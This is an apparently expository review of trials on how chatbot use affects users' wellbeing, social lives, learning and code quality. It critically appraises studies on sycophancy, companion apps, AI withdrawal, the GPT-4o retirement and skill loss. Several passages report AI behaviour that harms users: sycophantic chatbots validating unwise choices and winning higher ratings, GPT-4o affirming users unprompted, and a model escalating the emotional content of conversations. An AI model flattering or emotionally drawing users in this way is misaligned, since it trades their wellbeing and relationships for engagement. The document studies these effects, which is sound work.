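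This attachment did not come with better health. The confidence interval for the effect of friendliness on emotional health after one month runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the average effect was at most very small. People who discussed personal matters ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy. However, they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot once, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than directly caused harm. This comparison is weaker than the others because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

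The single-conversation group is more useful for showing which effects require repeated conversations, because its members also received randomly assigned doses. A month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points on the 100-point scale. One conversation had no detectable effect on that belief when people answered the same questions a month later.

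### When the ratings stay high

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier chatbots were also more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied sycophancy while keeping the instructions on tone the same. The researchers built three chatbots from one version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. Because GPT-4o tends to affirm users even when it isn't instructed to, the researchers added a second step for the neutral chatbot that removed validating language from each draft reply.

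The three-week study had 1,364 participants from a sample representative of US adults. A fourth group had no assigned chatbot, while participants in the other three held twelve conversations, choosing from 16 topics. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote these topics so that the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help a friend or neglecting sleep. Agreement is most likely to do harm in such conversations, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

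Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well throughout. Compared with the neutral group, they felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (Cohen's d of 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family. The difference between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

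Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. A statistical analysis attributes 41% of the loss of satisfaction to this smaller gap, but the researchers did not randomly assign the size of the gap, so something else could have caused both changes.

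Another possible explanation is that a chatbot that takes the user's side makes the other people in a quarrel look worse. The team tested this in an additional study with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more. This is evidence against the explanation, though blame could still build up over twelve conversations.

The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, while the other groups also reported their social satisfaction during the study. The result therefore shows that sycophantic chatbots left people less socially satisfied than neutral ones did, but not whether either group was worse off than people who used neither.

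In a separate study, 500 other people tried all three chatbots, unlabelled and for three turns each, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the rest to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer could easily read this result as evidence of quality. Because the two studies had different participants, they do not show whether users would still choose the sycophantic chatbot after noticing its effect on their friendships.

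### Would repeated ratings have revealed the problem?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the early appeal of the friendlier models faded, so a company that kept asking for ratings would have seen part of the problem. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the ratings showed no sign of a problem. Results also differed on a similar question about feeling understood by the AI, which fell over four weeks in one trial and rose over three weeks in the other.

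The difference in length between the two trials does not fully explain their different results. On Kirk and colleagues' trends, the advantage in engagingness was still about seven points at the twelfth session, where Ibrahim and colleagues stopped. If Kirk and colleagues had also stopped there, their trial would have shown less fading, but it would still have shown a decline in feeling understood rather than a rise.

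The difference between the comparison chatbots probably matters more. The relationship-avoiding models were designed to be cold, and users' growing tolerance of them accounts for about half of the narrowing. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot had the same tone as the sycophantic one, so users had less coldness to get used to. Relationship-seeking may also lose its appeal faster than sycophancy. A chatbot's jokes and stories about itself could become tiresome by the third week, whereas someone with a new problem may be just as pleased as before to hear that she is right. No trial has compared the two traits directly, so this is a guess.

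Even in the more reassuring case, repeated ratings would not have changed the decision of a company that picked the higher-scoring model, because people still found the relationship-seeking models four points more engaging at the twentieth session. The evidence against these models came from weekly questions about sadness and from health scales. In the sycophancy trial, the corresponding evidence came from a question about friends and family, and most rating buttons don't cover any of these topics.

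### Memory and companion apps

Both trials provide little evidence about personalisation. Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots had no memory, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial memory made little difference to appeal, mood or health, although participants noticed it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, mainly examined personalisation. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about the user.

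Akbulut and colleagues found that people's views of the chatbot's competence and usefulness, and their sense of closeness to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. The two kinds of personalisation had different effects on what people disclosed and how they received advice. The changes with repeated use occurred in every group, and every group had a chatbot, so the study could measure these changes only by comparing people's answers before and after. Some of the change could come from answering the same questions day after day.

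The study was also more controlled than ordinary use. In a pilot, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations and rewrote its instructions to prevent this. That was right for the participants, but a product without the same correction might affect people differently. Participants who missed a day had to leave the study, so the results come only from people willing to return five times.

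Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, an app sold as a companion. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with it or playing word games such as Wordle, and checked daily screenshots to confirm this. The word games are a better comparison than doing nothing because both groups had a daily task of the same length that involved typing words into an app.

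The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. Halfway through, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Only 155 people completed the study, so the confidence interval around a Cohen's d would extend about 0.31 on either side, and the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the loss of social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

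Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on differences within the Replika group. People who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot, such as feelings and consciousness, also reported that it affected their relationships more, mostly for the better (correlation 0.52). They propose that a desire for connection leads people to see the chatbot as human, and that this increases its influence on their social lives. But they did not assign anyone to see it that way. Word-game players who attributed human qualities to their games also reported larger effects (correlation 0.33), so some people may just give higher answers to both questions. Attributing human qualities was not linked to scores on a separate scale of social health.

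Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued using the app, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players who said they had continued playing. The Replika users had been told to use the app, and people who download a companion app because they want a companion may respond differently.

### Small effects and many outcomes

The five trials vary most in what they compare the chatbot with, which limits the conclusions that each can support.

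| Trial | People | Contact with the model | Comparison without regular chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | 1,506 people with one conversation, in a separate trial |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations in three weeks | A randomly assigned group, first and last surveys only |
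| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15–20 minutes a day for five days | None |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | A randomly assigned group playing word games |

Any effects the trials found on people's lives outside the conversation were small. A difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction would be hard for any one person to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small changes can add up because hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is reasonable if the effect lasts and occurs outside the study. The effect would matter much less if people's satisfaction recovered a week after they stopped using the systems.

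Small effects are also easier to confuse with chance, especially in trials that measure many outcomes. If researchers run 20 independent tests and none of the effects is real, the probability that at least one test is significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. All five teams registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose the most striking outcome afterwards.

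Kirk and colleagues also used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which starts with each test's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. The researchers sort the m p-values in a family of related tests from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × i/m, where i is its place in the order. They count that result and all those before it as significant. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant ones at or below 5%. Most of their main results on appeal and attachment have corrected p-values far below 0.05, but the faster rise in separation distress at higher doses only just passes, with a corrected p-value of 0.045.

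The finding that social satisfaction fell is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, not as one of their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for AI advice changed. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others, their intellectual humility or how favourably they compared themselves with the average person. The p-value of 0.022 for social satisfaction is adjusted for comparisons between several groups, but not fully for the number of outcomes the team measured. Another team should repeat the test with social satisfaction as the main outcome.

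### What participants report and why they take part

Most of these outcomes are answers to questionnaires. Participants can't know how their friendships would have gone without the chatbot, and asking them every week whether they are sad about the conversations ending may make them think about it more. Kirk and colleagues' goodbye task is stronger evidence because participants had to spend time on it. Akbulut and colleagues included a task in which the AI suggested impossible uses for a household object and participants had a financial incentive to reject them. Neither task measures what people do with their friends. A withdrawal experiment tests dependence more directly than asking people how sad they feel.

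Payment keeps people in a trial. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and about 85% of chatbot users did in the other studies that follow people for three weeks. If many more had dropped out, the results could describe only the people who enjoyed using the chatbot. But payment also changes what the trial measures. A user who would have given up on a cold chatbot after two days instead stays for a month and learns to like it. The rise in ratings for relationship-avoiding models may never happen in a market where people can switch to a friendlier product.

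The schedules also rule out most extreme use. Nobody in Kirk and colleagues' trial could spend the night talking to the study's chatbot, and the researchers provided a button for reporting harm. Such safeguards are necessary, but they mean the trials mostly measure moderate use by people who are well enough to sign up. The average effect can be near zero even if a few people are seriously harmed. Guingrich and Graziano found no larger social effects among their more vulnerable participants, but only 31 of them were in the Replika group.

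### Older models and short trials

Models change faster than researchers can run and publish trials. Ibrahim and colleagues collected their data between January and April 2026 using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which is far smaller than the leading systems, because they needed a model whose internal activations they could alter. These trials cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra is more persuasive or less sycophantic than either model.

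The main advantage of a dose-response design over a comparison of two named chatbots is that results about a behaviour should stay useful longer than results about a product. If a trial finds that moderate friendliness increases attachment, developers can measure how friendly a new model is and use the dose-response curve to estimate its effect. This assumes that people respond in the same way to the same amount of friendliness when it comes from a more capable model that speaks aloud and remembers them for years.

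No one can safely extend the trends beyond the last session either. If separation distress kept rising by 1.92 points a week, it would rise by about 100 points in a year, on a 100-point scale. At the rates Kirk and colleagues measured, friendlier models would lose their advantage in engagingness in the seventh week, but the advantage might equally level off at four points. Ibrahim and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

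Longer follow-up can change the conclusion. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 32 randomised trials of AI emotional support. It found that symptoms of depression and anxiety improved in the short term, but it found no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks, so the long-term result may partly reflect a lack of data.

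## Withdrawal experiments and service interruptions

Trials that give people a chatbot measure the effect of starting to use one. Someone who has used ChatGPT every working day for two years has changed how they write, search and ask for help, and a month-long trial with new users cannot reproduce those changes. Researchers can study long-term users by taking the assistant away from some of them and comparing them with those who keep it.

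The effect of stopping need not be the reverse of the effect of starting. A regular coffee drinker who stops may get a headache, but that does not mean coffee prevents headaches. Similarly, a programmer who has forgotten how to find bugs will work badly in the first week without a model, so the model would look helpful even if it had caused the loss of skill. A skill that faded over a year is also unlikely to return in two weeks, so a study of a short break can miss the damage altogether. Neither withdrawal experiments nor service interruptions show how a long-term user would have fared if they had never started.

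### Two weeks without an assistant

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. It randomly assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked over thirty assistants. Participants answered five surveys between the start and day 21, when the break ended, plus short daily questionnaires and a follow-up on day 35.

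About 84% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use of AI, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether an assistant can affect people's social lives even when they do not use it for company.

The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group, adjusting for where each person started. Differences are in standard deviations.

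| Outcome | During the break | Two weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 | Not measured |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Emotional state | Not significant | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Daily working time | −0.05 (not significant) | Not measured |
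| Feeling competent | Not significant at the end | +0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | Not significant at the end | +0.18 |

A difference of 0.10 is small. If loneliness scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. In the daily questionnaires, the gap between the groups in both the number of interactions and the time spent socialising widened over the fortnight, which suggests that social contact built up gradually.

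The loneliness result has a p-value of 0.028, and Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more. They departed from their registered plan by using every survey instead of only the last one, which made the estimate more precise. An analysis closer to the plan gave estimates of similar size and direction. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, so the true effect may be below 0.10.

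People may have got less done in the same working time. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and others accepted lower standards, for example by sending a professor an email in unpolished English. Participants also felt more ownership of what they produced. With ten people and no control group, the diaries cannot show how common these reactions are, but they show that the work can change while the hours stay the same.

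### Length of use and the follow-up

Relative to the one-day group, loneliness fell more during the break among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer than among newer users. Daily minutes of AI use made no difference, though the heaviest users should have gained most from stopping if an assistant made people lonely simply by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over the years. The result fits that explanation, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in age, work or personality, and the researchers could not randomly assign how long someone had been a user.

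Participants' own accounts give some support to the idea that AI replaces small requests between people. When asked how their social interactions had changed, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to others for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as a recipe. A larger share, 18.8%, described seeking more contact in general, and about 42% reported little or no change. In the Korean diaries, participants worried about burdening others with questions they could look up themselves, which may explain why people don't ask each other more often. Some who did ask found the human help better.

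The gains in competence and autonomy appeared only at the follow-up, perhaps because people need time to notice what they managed without help. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group). The larger loneliness effect at day 35 is weak evidence that the benefit grew, because the estimate comes from fewer people and is less precise.

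It is also unclear why the effect on loneliness would last once people had their assistants back. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group (by 0.43 standard deviations). Yet ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use. Participants may have cut down on other assistants, which those records do not cover, or they may have overstated how much they had cut down. If they overstated it, they may also have understated their loneliness.

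### What the one-day control can rule out

Participants often guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control group that never stopped using AI would have a very different idea of the study from a group that gave it up. Having everyone spend at least one day without AI makes the two groups' experiences more alike and screens out people who would refuse to stop at all. However, the experiment then measures only the effect of the extra thirteen days without AI.

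The one-day control does not remove the problem, since people still know whether they have given up AI for a day or two weeks. Dropout also differed between the groups. In the two-week group, 86% answered the last survey of the break, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If the control participants who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of stopping. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout using what they knew about each person, but they could not adjust for reasons they did not measure.

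Everyone in the trial had agreed to stop using AI for $40 a week. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a survey of US adults, found that in March 2026 people wanted $124.50 on average to give up generative AI for a month, though the median was only $11.40. The trial's payment, about $170 a month, would have been enough for most people, so those left out were probably the ones who depend on AI most. Timing can also affect who takes part. One of the Korean students said she would not have joined the diary study if she had had a coding assignment that week.

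Of the participants in the two-week group who completed the break, 81% kept to it fully. The extension could detect ChatGPT messages sent from a phone, but the researchers relied on participants to report using other assistants there. Such lapses would usually make the measured effect smaller.

A harder problem is that the trial had no group that gave up something else. Two weeks without video streaming might also free an evening for friends, and agreeing to any break may prompt people to think about how they spend their time. Some of the two-week group credited free time and fewer distractions (9.2%) or being more present in conversations (8.5%), which could follow from many kinds of break. Evidence that does not depend on a break would help, such as an experiment with 12,365 French adults, reported by Fortune (2026), which found that talking to a chatbot over four weeks left people lonelier.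 Adding a group that gave up a different app for the same pay would directly test whether other breaks have the same effect.

### Lessons from social media

The short break for the control group comes from research on social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election, while the control group left for only the first week (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). Meta, which owns both platforms, switched the accounts off itself. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among 19,857 Facebook users and by 0.041 among 15,585 Instagram users. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes.

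A trial of 625 people would be too small to detect effects of this size. The AI experiment showed no significant effect on emotional state, but the true effect could still be as large as Facebook's.

Allcott and colleagues also tracked some participants' phones and found that about three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. People without AI may likewise spend more time on search engines, as the Korean participants did. Allcott's team also compared its experimental results with correlations in the same data and found that the correlations were biased in unpredictable directions, which is a good reason to pay for an experiment.

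Both experiments removed a service from scattered individuals whose friends and colleagues kept it. If a whole office lost its AI assistants at once, people might ask each other for help more readily, or they might all be too busy to give it.

### When everyone loses access at once

Interruptions imposed by a company or government avoid the selection bias of studies that rely on volunteers. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and researchers used the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that affects some people but not others like them. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Italian software developers became less productive, but *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant overall effect over a short period, and an improvement among less experienced developers. GitHub Copilot and other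 AI tools remained available, so neither study measures the effect of losing AI tools altogether.

Some interruptions leave the product running but change the chatbot's personality, and users feel that they have lost someone. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums in the 30 days before and after two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum.

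Among posts that expressed a loss of attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The change was sudden, so the updates probably caused the reaction. But the percentages are of posts, and an unpopular update draws unhappy people to a forum, so they don't measure the share of users who were upset. De Freitas also acknowledges that such words are not a clinical assessment.

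### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but after protests it restored the model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. Since only paying users could still choose GPT-4o, the share among people with access to it was probably higher.

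The retirement of GPT-4o is messy as an experiment because there was no single date on which everyone lost access to the model. Users could also move straight to a newer model with adjustable warmth. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use GPT-4o through the company's programming interface. Some users had also lost part of their access earlier. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation.

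Two analyses of posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o show what the protesters said they had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many protesters also objected to losing the choice of model, a complaint about how the company treated them that could arise without any emotional bond.

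Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and posting peaked around the February retirement. A language model classified the posts by stated reason. Of the 22,879 posts with an explicit reason, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count in two categories.

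These posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each on average, and Lai's came from only 381. A few determined people can therefore account for much of the total. Searching for a protest hashtag also leaves out everyone who changed models without minding, so the data cannot be used to estimate how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users.

### What grief shows about welfare

The protests are good evidence that some people valued GPT-4o well above the replacements on offer, and that for many of them the value was personal, but they don't show whether using it had made those people's lives better. Someone may grieve as much after leaving a bad relationship as after losing a good one. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a woman who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion but was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to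 eight. Kirk and colleagues' trial likewise found more separation distress with friendlier chatbots but no average change in emotional health.

Losing access to a chatbot can harm people even if using it didn't. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can give people security and support but leaves them exposed to the decisions of the company that runs it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users describe grief comparable to losing a person, and that no platform has introduced deliberate endings for these relationships. A company could make a chatbot's retirement less painful by giving users longer notice or a chance to say goodbye, regardless of how the preceding years of use affected them.

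To measure the effects of retiring a model, researchers would need to survey the same users before the retirement and for months afterwards, and compare them with similar users who kept the model. A company could arrange this by randomly choosing which users lose the model first. Half might keep it for three more months, and both groups would answer the same questions about friends, sleep and work.

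## Judging skill, work and advice after the outcome is known

Delayed grading can test whether a model's help was any good, whereas withdrawal experiments show only how people fare without the model. Researchers record how well someone does with the model's help, or how good its advice seems at the time, and wait for the consequences. They then measure the outcome with a test, or ask the user or another person to judge it.

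The right grader depends on the question. An exam can show whether a student learned anything, and a programmer can find out whether a colleague's code is easy to change, but often only the user knows whether she took the advice. Researchers wait between minutes and months to measure the outcome, and in some of the best-known studies they measure it almost immediately.

### Practice with help, then a test without it

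In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students GPT-4 while they practised maths, then tested them without it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the randomised trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. One group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

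| Group | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% above the control group | 17% below the control group |
| GPT Tutor | 127% above the control group | Loss largely avoided |

These percentages are relative to the control group's grades, so an increase of 127% is possible only if the control group averaged about 44% or less in practice. The practice grades ranked the two tutors correctly, but they made GPT Base look helpful when its users had fallen behind the control group. They also overstated the benefit of GPT Tutor, whose users had practice grades more than double the control group's but no reported advantage in the exam. Bastani and colleagues think students relied on GPT Base to get through the problems without learning how to solve them.

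A similar loss can appear after ten to fifteen minutes of using an assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fractions experiments, the researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up.

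| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first fractions experiment probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that check by copying. The check excluded 43 of 163 people in the control group but only 6 of 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions from the start. In the repeat, the researchers screened everyone before introducing the AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions and later removed it, so both groups lost a form of help. The effect size fell from 0.45 to a small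 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so students with an exam to pass might try harder.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new for work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a Cohen's d of 0.74. The paper describes this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. With 26 people in each group, the confidence interval for d runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large.

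The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the control group ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the control group had encountered more errors and had to fix them without help. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, so the result may also apply to experienced programmers.

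### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In both studies, how people used the assistant was related to what they could do without it. In the repeated fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% among those who had asked for hints or clarification. Among the programmers, the four who let the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The four who repeatedly had the assistant check and fix their code took 31 minutes and had the lowest score, 24%, so spending longer with the assistant did not guarantee more learning.

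People chose how to use the assistant, so asking for explanations may not be what protected their learning. The 37 people in the fractions experiment who said they had not used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had its help. People who turn down help are probably more able or more determined, and a pretest of three easy problems did not detect the difference. People who ask for hints may differ in the same way. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, has the same weakness. It found that cheaper access led people to use AI more and that those who requested it did worse once it was gone, but participants decided for themselves whether to request it.

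GPT Tutor is stronger evidence because Bastani and colleagues decided which students received it. Their result suggests that a developer can avoid much of the loss by changing how the assistant responds. This matters because many students may not ask for explanations on their own. According to the education think tank FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

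### How long the loss lasts

The fractions, reading and programming tests came within minutes of the AI being removed, so they measured what people had learned but not what they would remember. The gap could narrow if both groups later remember little, or if the AI group catches up by learning on the job. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) that found a lasting drop in performance among undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework.

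Observational data cover longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to two elite competitions, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users on the competitions' rosters. Among people who began in the AI era and reached the university competition, a shift towards AI-like practice was even associated with better performance without AI. The study suggests that qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and screen out those who use it as a replacement. But these users chose their own habits, and Codeforces does not enforce a ban on AI, so results on the site may include AI help.

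*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effects of AI on learning did not differ significantly between shorter and longer interventions. The length of an intervention is how long students used AI, not how long researchers waited before testing them. If students use AI for a whole term and take the test the next day, the results don't show what they will remember a year later.

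AI can also affect the learning of people who never use it. FutureEd describes an experiment, reported in the draft *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths trial, thinks that teachers may have let AI write homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the material was not good enough. Teachers may like the tool because it saves them time, so asking them to rate it could easily miss the harm to their students.

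### Code that somebody else has to change

In software, too, the person who writes the code is often not the one who later has to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested in *Echoes of AI* whether code written with AI is harder for the next programmer to work with. In the first phase, programmers added a feature to a small web application and submitted 76 working solutions, 39 of them written with AI assistance. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned other programmers to extend one of these solutions without AI, and 75 succeeded. Over 90% of participants were professionals.

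The median time in the first phase was 30.7% shorter with AI. The table shows the results after somebody else took over.

| Measure in the second phase | Code first written with AI | Code first written without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to extend it | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average quality score (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code run by its tests | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
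| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of these differences is significant. A further analysis found that code quality was 0.10 points higher when the first programmer was a habitual AI user. The quality score comes from a tool made by CodeScene, the employer of the study's first author. The tool counts structural flaws such as tangled logic but does not measure whether the code is secure.

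The null result is evidence against a large effect on the next programmer, but not against a modest one in either direction. The confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in the second phase, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect (a d of 0.5). With 75 people, the chance was about 57% for a medium effect and 17% for a small one.

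Two features of the study could also hide a problem. Borg and colleagues randomly assigned code to the second programmers, but the first programmers largely chose whether to use AI. The AI users included more beginners in Java, the language of the application. The researchers adjusted for skill in one analysis, but other differences between the two groups may remain. Also, only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. Many of the others may have been busy, but anyone who gave up because the code was too confusing is missing from the results.

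The application was also small, and each piece of code was handed to a new programmer only once. Borg and colleagues worry more about the amount of code that AI produces than about the quality of each file. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to a system of about 2,500. Most were comments, tests and a styling library, and the code's quality score was among the highest in the study, but the next programmer still had far more to read. In the first phase, nobody working without AI added more than 660 lines.

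Borg and colleagues also summarise two larger, longer studies of software development. Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another company. Over two to eight months, developers with access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only indicator of quality was how often the code could be built into a working program. This rate fell with access to Copilot at Accenture, but across the three companies combined it did not differ between developers with and without access.

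He and colleagues (2026) studied 806 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to estimate the effect of adopting Cursor, an AI code editor. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Adopters produced code much faster, but the code became more complex and set off more warnings from automatic checks. The researchers concluded that early gains in speed tend to give way to a growing maintenance burden. The subtraction removes stable differences between projects and trends that affect all of them, but not the effects of other changes in the adopting projects at the same time. For example, if a team adopted Cursor just as it started a major expansion, its code would have grown more complex anyway.

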